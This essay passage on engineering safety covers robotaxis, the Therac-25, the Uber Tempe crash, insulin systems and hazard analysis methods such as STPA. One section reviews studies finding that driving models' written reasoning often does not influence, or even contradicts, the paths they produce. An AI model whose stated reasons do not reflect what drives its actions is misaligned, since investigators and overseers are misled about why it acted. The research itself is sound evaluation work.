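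Waymo's remote staff advise cars during trips, and its engineers changed the whole fleet's software after the San Francisco power cut. Héder therefore goes too far in claiming that autonomous systems do away with on-the-spot decisions altogether. Designers get more than one chance to specify what they want, but they can correct a specification only after someone notices what it lacks, and in an emergency a car has to act on the specification it already has.

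### Learned software without a readable rule

Even if engineers could state the goal completely, they would not know from that how a learned component will work toward it. Such a component is usually a neural network. A network for camera images receives the brightness of each pixel as a number. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. After many layers, the network produces a score for each possible answer, such as "pedestrian" or "road sign".

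During training, a program compares a neural network's scores with the correct answers for many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. No engineer decides what any one weight should mean. A person can print out all the weights and check every multiplication without finding a rule such as "brake if someone is pushing a bicycle across the road". The network may well make the car brake in that situation, but the behaviour depends on millions of weights together.

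A neural network's behaviour in new situations is hard to predict. One program's output for a pedestrian changed between two nearly identical video frames, and Rueß and Burton note that researchers have caused networks to make errors by changing a single pixel. Training also relies on a partly random search, so the finished network can be wrong even about examples it was trained on.

Researchers have developed many ways to explain what a network does. Each recovers something useful, but none produces the missing rule.

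| Method | What it can recover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map over an image | Which areas influenced the answer most | What the network did with those areas |
| Simple stand-in model | A readable rule that gives similar answers in similar cases | Whether the network works in the same way |
| Analysis of internal signals | Patterns that go with a concept, such as "cyclist" | How all the patterns combine into a decision |
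| Altered inputs | Whether removing a pedestrian changes the answer | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| Reasons that the model writes itself | An account that people can follow | Whether the account influenced the decision |

Investigators are most tempted to rely on a system's written reasons, because reading them takes no special training. These reasons come from vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, generate text about the scene and then produce a path for the car. Several recent studies tested whether the path depends on the text.

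*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained for the study with different kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, while leaving out information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. The study proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. But each model was trained separately, so the comparison could not show whether the reasoning affects the plan within any one model.

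Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore changed the text inside four finished models. They kept the camera images the same, rewrote the model's reasoning and had the model produce a new path. A rewrite might replace a nudge to the left with a nudge to the right. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

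*effect of meaning = shift after changed meaning − shift after paraphrase*

The researchers compared each effect with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Changing the text's meaning had the largest effect in Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, where the path moved 19.46 per cent as far. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the path moved more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler (15.65 per cent on average) than when they changed its meaning (3.26 per cent). These two models seem to depend on some text being present, but much less on its meaning.

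A driving model can react weakly to false text and still be safe. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts a sentence claiming that the road is clear, a good model should ignore the sentence. The weak reaction matters more for explaining the car's behavior, because if the path hardly depends on the text, an investigator cannot rely on the text to learn why the car took it.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the path that came with it. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection of driving data. Alpamayo-1.5, tested on another collection, matched in only 71 of 155, slightly below the half expected by chance. Some of these mismatches may come from the measure, which is based on the side where the path ends, so text describing a small nudge to the right could count as a contradiction on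 a road that bends left.

AutoVLA's text usually names the correct direction, but changing the text's meaning barely changes the path. The text and path can agree without one causing the other, because both depend on the same images. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that withheld images and other inputs. It describes the reasoning as "functionally decorative with respect to action" and produced in parallel with the path.

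*dVLM-AD* (2025) reports that some driving models announce a stop while planning to accelerate, and that the design it proposes, which generates text by a different method, is more consistent. Greater consistency would remove some obvious contradictions, but a model's written reasons could match its driving without influencing it. All these results come from research models, and none of the studies tested the software in Waymo's commercial fleet. The results still show that nobody should accept a driving model's written reasons as evidence without testing whether those reasons influence the driving.

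### Behaviour that appears only in use

Some behaviour would remain unpredictable even if engineers could examine every component, because it depends on the machine's surroundings. Héder asks readers to imagine two driverless cars that differ only in colour. Pedestrians notice the pale grey one later than the bright yellow one, so it has more accidents. Engineers could not find the cause by reading the code, because both cars run the same software, and the design documents may treat them as the same product.

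Héder's other examples concern the machine's own hardware. Computers slow themselves down when they overheat, so a car's computer may do fewer calculations on a hot day and recognise the same scene less well. The software can also steer the car into conditions that damage the hardware it runs on. He compares this to a computer made of DNA that plays perfect noughts and crosses as long as the chemical conditions are right. If they deteriorate, it may make a wrong move, and its rules of play cannot detect the fault. Similarly, a proof about software holds only while the hardware works properly.

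Automated insulin systems can produce surprises at night even when the sensor, control program and pump are all working normally. If a wearer lies on the sensor, the pressure may reduce the flow of fluid around it, and the reading falls even though the wearer's blood glucose has not changed. The program reduces or stops the insulin, as it should after a low reading, and the wearer's glucose then rises for lack of insulin.

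The MAX crashes are partly an example of this problem, because Boeing had to predict what pilots would do. It assumed that they would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within four seconds, as they would if the stabiliser's motor ran away. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also set off several other warnings at once. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, American accident investigators found that Boeing had not tested how the combination would affect pilots. They also found that the pilots on both accident flights, and on an earlier flight that landed safely, responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. McDermid and colleagues think that a simulation with pilots reacting to failures could have revealed the danger.

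Once people have noticed an unexpected effect, they can test for it. A carmaker can compare paint colours, and the maker of an insulin system can program it to treat a sudden drop in glucose at night as a possible false reading. The list of known effects grows, but nobody can show that it is complete. Héder therefore recommends repeated trials to find out which machines users feel they can predict. Such trials would be useful, but they measure users' confidence, not how predictable the machines are. A passenger may feel sure of a car after a hundred smooth rides, and the car may still do something unexpected on the next one.

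### Are accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in certain technologies. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what he called an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly follows another, with little slack and few chances to pause. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

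Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make a system less safe by adding interactions. He also saw a dilemma for managers, because operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are unexpected, but tight coupling requires them to follow rehearsed procedures at once. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could tolerate and improve some other technologies, such as aviation.

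Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called "high-reliability organisations", which seemed to escape the dilemma. These included air traffic control centres and the crews of aircraft carriers, who land jets on a short, crowded deck. The carrier crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but under pressure, whoever had the relevant experience made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant training and overlapping checks made this possible.

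Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with both Perrow and the Berkeley group. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and her colleagues argued that Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can choose designs with fewer interactions and looser coupling. They thought the Berkeley group had studied settled technologies whose dangers people already understood well. They also objected to treating reliability and safety as the same thing, since a system of reliable parts can still fail. Leveson sees accidents as failures to control interactions, and she built a method of hazard analysis on that idea.

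The MAX supports Leveson on the main point. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on the KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power over the stabiliser and moved it only once per activation. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. So Boeing had a less dangerous design available, and the complexity of modern aircraft did not force it to choose the other one. After the crashes, it changed MCAS on the MAX to use two sensors.

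Perrow's defenders could reply that the organisation knew how to build the safer version but still did not carry it over to the airliner. This is a fair point about companies under commercial pressure, but it is weaker than the claim that accidents are inevitable. That claim is also hard to test, because however many safe years pass, the accident may still be to come. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Perrow could accept that figure, but it shows that "inevitable" accidents can be rare enough that most people keep flying.

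His two properties are more useful for comparing designs. A single robotaxi on a quiet street is fairly loosely coupled, because it can usually stop and wait. During the San Francisco power cut, however, hundreds of cars became tightly coupled because they shared a pool of remote staff. An insulin system leaves more time, since a wearer can often eat sugar or switch off the pump before the problem becomes serious.

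The lessons from aircraft carriers apply less directly, because a carrier's safety depends on many trained people who watch the same events and have the authority to intervene. A robotaxi company can organise its control room this way, but it no longer has a driver watching from inside the car.

### Can trials replace explanations?

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but later proved useless or harmful. London concluded that careful evidence that a tool works protects patients better than a requirement that someone can explain it. His condition was that doctors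 use the tool only for the tasks on which researchers have validated it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a different view in the same year, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She wants developers to build models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up by hand. She argues that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original model in every case, people wouldn't need the model. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She found that they often do about as well as complicated ones on data in tables, such as ages and test results.

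In a project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the records had died less often, because hospitals had treated them as urgent cases and sent many straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers spotted the error because they could read the rule, and they worried that a neural network trained on the same records had learned the same pattern without their being able to see it.

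London could answer that this model had never been through a proper trial. A test on more records from the same hospitals would probably have missed the fault, because those records contain the same pattern. A trial in which the model guided real decisions might have caught it, but perhaps only after patients had been harmed. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because inspecting a model can remove some dangerous errors before a trial begins.

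London's argument is strongest for drugs. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and researchers can randomly assign patients to take it and measure the effects they care about. Rudin's alternative is rarely available, because chemists cannot simply replace a useful drug with one whose action they understand. Explanations still have some value, since doctors who know how two drugs work can sometimes tell that combining them is dangerous.

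The best way to design and check a diagnostic tool depends largely on its data. If the tool works from a table of blood results and symptoms, Rudin is probably right that developers should first try a readable model. If it examines X-rays or tissue samples, neural networks are often hard to match, and a good trial may be the best available evidence that the tool works. That evidence can go out of date when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients, and London's condition then requires a new validation.

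Many automated insulin delivery systems use equations that engineers can read, and researchers have tested these systems in randomised trials. Both are possible because the program has only one main quantity to control, the patient's glucose level.

Neither argument applies well to a vehicle that drives through a city. A company can change its robotaxis' software every few weeks, whereas aspirin stays the same. The most serious situations are also rare and varied, so good average performance may hide a bad response to one of them. London's argument can still support a narrow claim, for example that one software version has fewer crashes of common types on the streets where it has driven a lot.

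Developers cannot apply Rudin's proposal to the whole vehicle, because nobody has built a fully readable model that drives from camera images as well as learned software does. They can apply it to parts of the car, such as by writing a rule that rejects any path passing too close to a detected cyclist. The rule works only if the learned software detects the cyclist, but investigators can at least check afterwards whether the car obeyed it. They need checks like this because the family of someone killed by a robotaxi will want to know why that car hit that person, which average performance figures don't explain.

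## Finding hazards before release

An accident investigator works back from an accident to its cause. In hazard analysis, engineers do the same for accidents they want to prevent. They list the states in which their machine could hurt someone, then search for anything that could cause those states. What they find depends on the questions they ask, and for decades they mainly asked which part might break.

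### Asking how parts break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military introduced in the late 1940s, starts from the parts. An analyst takes each part in turn, writes down every way it can fail and works out what would happen to the whole machine. For automated insulin delivery, the first few rows might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | What happens to the wearer |
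|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reads too low | The program withholds insulin and glucose rises |
| Sensor | Reads too high | The program gives too much insulin and glucose falls |
| Tube | Blocks | Insulin does not arrive, although the program has ordered it |
| Radio link | Drops out | The program has no new readings to work from |

Many companies then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first, which can mislead them. A rare, easily detected failure that kills people might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and rank below a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

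Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for a missile launch system. The analyst puts one bad outcome at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks what could cause each of those causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If the analyst has a probability for every cause at the bottom, two rules give the probability of the outcome at the top:

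*P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B), if both are rare*

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent*

Suppose the outcome at the top of the fault tree is that a sleeping wearer's glucose falls dangerously and no alarm sounds. This requires the sensor to read far too high, so that the program gives too much insulin, and the alarm to stay silent. If the sensor makes this error on one night in 1,000 and the alarm fails on one night in 100, multiplying these rates gives one night in 100,000. But the alarm uses the same sensor, so when the sensor reads too high, the alarm receives no low reading and stays silent. The true figure is therefore about one night in 1,000, a hundred times worse. Experienced analysts look for shared causes like this one, but the calculation doesn't show whether they have missed any.

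Calculated probabilities have been badly wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an airliner's lithium-ion battery. The manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Leveson and Thomas also have a more basic objection. Both methods divide a system into pieces, study the pieces and combine the results, which works only if the pieces behave the same way alone as together and do not affect one another through feedback loops. They accept that these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical machines. An insulin system does not meet them because it is designed as a feedback loop.

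A system can be hazardous even when none of its parts is broken, so checking it part by part may not reveal the hazard. In Washington State, a local car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them all, though nothing was broken. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

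### The Therac-25

The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, did a fault tree analysis in March 1983. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The danger was that the strong beam might switch on while the turntable was in the position for electrons.

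In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. One software routine had already read the first entry and begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and it did not read the entry again. A second routine, which controlled the turntable, used the corrected entry. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam stayed set for X-rays, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two.

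The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report later simulations that put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, a second patient received one in the same way and died the following month.

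After the first overdose, engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), tested the machine for a day but did not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist and the operator later reproduced it by practising until they could make the correction fast enough.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error but injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries triggered the error. It injured nobody because the machine had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from switching on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software to keep patients safe.

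The 1983 fault tree could not have revealed the danger, because the analysts had left programming errors out of it. They argued that extensive testing had reduced such errors. They also noted that software does not wear out, but that was no protection against an error that had been in the program from the start. They assumed that computer mistakes would come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as stray particles. The tree did contain a box for "Computer selects wrong mode", to which the analysts gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

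It is hard to see how anyone could have justified the probability assigned to this error. Failure rates for computer chips could not predict how often it would occur, because it appeared whenever an operator made a certain correction quickly enough, and operators type faster with practice.

After an overdose in Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, changed the design and told users in a letter that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It had no basis for this number either. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange striped burns a few months later, the hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that letter.

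The Therac-25 is better evidence against these analysts' assumptions than against fault trees in general. The analysts could have asked how the computer might select the wrong mode, but the method also allowed them to assign that event a probability without investigating its causes. A fault tree that included independent hardware would at least have been closer to the truth, because a second safeguard would also have had to fail. That protection has since become less common. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

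### Looking for unsafe control

In Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask which commands could put the system into a hazardous state, and then why a person or computer might give them. A broken part is one of many possible reasons. Automated insulin delivery can illustrate the four steps of the analysis.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas count anything of value that the people concerned would find it unacceptable to lose. For an insulin system, the obvious loss is the wearer's death or injury, and a manufacturer might add that the wearer gives up on the treatment. The analysts then list the hazards of the system as a whole. Two are enough here:

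- The wearer has more insulin at work than their glucose and food call for.
- The wearer has less insulin at work than their body needs.

"The sensor reads too low" is a possible cause of a hazard and concerns a single part, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who list it now might stop looking for other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the wearer must always have enough insulin at work for their body's needs".

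In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Its core is the insulin loop of program, pump, body and sensor. The wearer is also a controller because they set the target, report meals and can stop the pump. The wearer's doctor adjusts the settings, and the manufacturer supplies software and issues warnings.

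Every controller in the diagram works from a process model, its representation of the thing it controls. The program's process model consists of its estimates of the wearer's glucose and the insulin still active. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still give a dangerous command if its process model is wrong, as it was at Warsaw, when the airliner's computers classed it as still flying after it had landed.

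The third step is to consider four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists them for the program's command to deliver insulin.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The program orders no insulin while the wearer's glucose is high and rising |
| The controller gives it | The program orders a correction dose while glucose is already falling fast |
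| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Insulin for a meal arrives an hour after the food |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The program keeps the rate high after glucose has returned to the target |

Each example includes the circumstances because few commands are always unsafe, and engineers would leave out any that were. The same correction dose of insulin can be necessary when blood glucose is 14 mmol/L and dangerous when it is 4 mmol/L.

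Finally, analysts write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists causes to look for, including software, human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. For example, the program might order no insulin at a high glucose level because the sensor reads too low, perhaps because the wearer is lying on it. The radio link might also have dropped out and left the program with an old reading, or the doctor might have entered the wrong target. Analysts also have to consider safe commands that have no effect, such as an order for insulin when the tube is blocked.

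### A sensor that reads too low

The first of these scenarios has occurred on a large scale. On 24 November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave readings below the wearer's real glucose level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" by 7 January 2026.

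The number of injuries had risen from 736 in mid-November, the figure in an earlier FDA alert (Alabama Board of Medical Examiners, *FDA ALERT*). The problem affected about 3 million sensors. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 60 of the injuries known at the time of the first alert were in the United States, and that none of the American cases was fatal.

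These figures count injuries associated with the sensors, which may not have caused all of them. The FDA's warning is mainly about decisions that people make because of a false reading, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. The agency did not say how many of the injured used automated delivery. The recall shows that the sensor error is real and widespread, but an analyst still has to work out how a closed-loop system would respond to it.

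Take a wearer whose target is 6 mmol/L and whose glucose falls by 2 mmol/L for each unit of insulin. Suppose the sensor always reads 7 mmol/L too low. When the real level is 13, the program receives a reading of 6. It computes a correction of (6 − 6) ÷ 2 = 0 units, although the wearer needs (13 − 6) ÷ 2 = 3.5. If the real level did fall to 6, the sensor would show −1, or more likely an error or its lowest value, and the program would stop the insulin. A closed loop keeps the *reading* at the target, so with a constant error the wearer ends up at

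*real glucose = target + amount by which the sensor reads too low*

which is 6 + 7 = 13 mmol/L. Real sensors do not err by a constant amount, and commercial programs have limits that this simple version lacks. But taking more frequent readings would not help, because every reading contains the same error.

A sensor that reads too high is more immediately dangerous than one that reads too low. An error of 3 mmol/L would leave the same wearer at 6 − 3 = 3 mmol/L, low enough to cause confusion and, if it falls further, unconsciousness. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports that Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors in 2024 for reading too high, with two injuries and no deaths at the time. An analyst should therefore write scenarios for errors in both directions, even after a recall that involves only one.

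Unlike the calculation, the control structure shows that the wearer relies on the same sensor as the program they are supposed to supervise. If the screen shows 3.5 when the wearer's real level is 10.5, the wearer may eat sugar while the program withholds insulin. Both responses are sensible given the reading, but both push the real level up. The analyst could therefore require the system to request a separate blood test when the readings don't fit the insulin it has given. The FDA similarly advises wearers to use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, though this is of little use to someone who is asleep.

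An ordinary failure-mode table would also have found the faulty sensor in this recall, because most engineers would have thought of "reads too low", the first row of the example above. STPA mainly helps the analyst see how the program and the wearer can make the same error worse. With STPA, the analyst also takes a working sensor under a sleeping wearer as seriously as a defective one.

### Harm without any fault

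The car industry's older standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with accidents in which nothing breaks, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, as well as misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee. For medical devices, ISO 14971 requires makers to consider hazards in normal use as well as after a fault.

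Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that turn them into dangerous behaviour. For example, a camera program might be poor at recognising people whose upper bodies are hidden. This might not matter for weeks, until it rains and pedestrians open their umbrellas. The car could then miss someone even if the camera and computer were both working properly.

The standard divides the situations that a car may meet into four areas:

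| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles these situations safely, and its engineers know it | The engineers know that the car may behave dangerously here |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has considered these situations | The car would behave dangerously, and nobody has realised it |

Engineers can shrink the known hazardous area by improving the function or by narrowing the operating domain, for example by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain. To shrink the unknown hazardous area, they first have to discover what is in it through analysis, simulation and driving. They aim to show that the remaining risk in both areas is acceptable. Because they can't count situations nobody has thought of, they can only estimate the risk in the unknown area.

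### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of an employee at the wheel, and its system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software's interpretation of the woman changed before the crash. The table summarises the main changes described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

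| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
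| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer round |

The car detected the woman when she was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but each time its software reclassified her, it erased the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It usually assumed that she was standing still until it had recorded a few more positions, and then that she was travelling along a lane like other traffic. The software therefore did not recognise that she was steadily crossing the road from left to right.

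The designers had also not properly provided for people who cross away from a marked crossing. The software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of reaching the other side. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

A second design decision delayed the braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. So when avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. It did not warn the employee when that second began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

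The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and an increase in deceleration of 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 metres to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, and then waited for one second. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

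The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The two are closely connected, because the engineers relied mainly on the employee in the emergencies that their software was not allowed to handle.

Uber had also removed a safeguard. The car, a Volvo, had its own factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and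 assumed that its sensors would work ideally, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy with a bicycle or slow considerably before hitting it. As with the Therac-25, a new computer system had replaced an older protection without doing everything the older one did.

This accident is hard to place in the four areas of ISO 21448, because a situation can be known to a company and still be missing from the engineers' specification. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its training course used moving dummies to prepare employees for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and employees told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The trainers knew about the hazard, but the software had no adequate response to it. Similarly, some people at Boeing and the FAA knew about changes to the 737 MAX that their colleagues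 did not know about.

The engineers may not have known how the erased records and the one-second delay would combine. Each rule had a plausible purpose. An analyst using STPA would have asked why the car might fail to brake for a person in its path, and could have traced the problem to the erased records from there. That scenario is easy to write in hindsight, but in 2017 it would have been one of a great many.

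After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Engineers could have made all these changes before the crash if someone had pointed out the hazard to them.

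### Which method finds more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which nothing failed. They say it also took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those who used STPA found the cause. This is the most persuasive part of their evidence, because hindsight could not have helped the analysts. But Leveson invented the method and Thomas teaches it, and other researchers have had more mixed results.

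In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found more software safety requirements with STPA, which supports Leveson and Thomas. But they took longer with it, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners.

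Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to the same system for avoiding collisions with the car in front. The overall results were similar, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company that replaced FMEA with STPA would miss some component failures, so it would be wiser to use both.

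All these comparisons are limited because they mostly count findings. Ten scenarios about a warning light matter less than one about a beam that switches on at the wrong strength. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides a problem and how well they know the machine. Above all, nobody has a full list of the hazards, so a study can show that one method found more than another but not how many both missed.

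### Why no list is ever complete

STPA's orderly tables make it look more complete than it is. Once analysts have listed every command, they can check that they have considered all four ways each could be unsafe, but they have no similar way to check that they have thought of every circumstance, such as a ferry crossing or an operator who types fast. Leveson and Thomas overstate STPA's coverage when they write that including software and people ensures that an analysis covers all potential causes of a loss.

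Thomas's later work is more cautious. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a more formal procedure whose aims include helping newcomers who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. The procedure can reveal gaps within the structure that analysts have drawn, but not parts of the world that they left out of it.

The San Francisco power cut shows how much an STPA analysis depends on what the diagram includes. If analysts had drawn one robotaxi and one remote agent, the third row of the STPA table would have led them to ask what happens when the agent answers too late. A slightly longer wait at the junction would have seemed harmless, and they would have had to draw the whole fleet to find the danger.

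There is a way to estimate how much analysts have missed, which ecologists use to count fish. Two teams study the same system separately. If the first finds *a* hazards, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them appear on both lists, then

*estimated total = a × b ÷ c*

If the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are still missing. A small overlap suggests that many more remain, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that few do, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to find and overlook the same hazards. If two teams at AECL had both left out software errors, they could have agreed on every item and still missed the error that killed the patients in Tyler.

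## What testing can and cannot show

Running the machine and watching what it does can reveal hazards that no analyst listed. But a run in which nothing goes wrong is usually weaker evidence of safety than people expect.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. A trial could be a night with an insulin system or a mile in a robotaxi. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

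*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would produce such luck less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 300 nights without a dangerous low, the maker of an insulin system can claim with 95 per cent confidence that such lows happen on fewer than one night in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 nights are too few to show that. A system that fails on one night in 200 would have no failures in 300 nights about 22 per cent of the time. After *n* nights, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n* with no failures, 4.7 ÷ *n* with one and 6.3 ÷ *n* with two.

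The rule also requires independent trials that resemble future use. When 800 robotaxis drive for an hour on an ordinary evening, their company gains 800 hours of experience with traffic but only one hour with the city's electricity supply. A million such hours would not show how the fleet behaves in a blackout.

### How many miles would be enough

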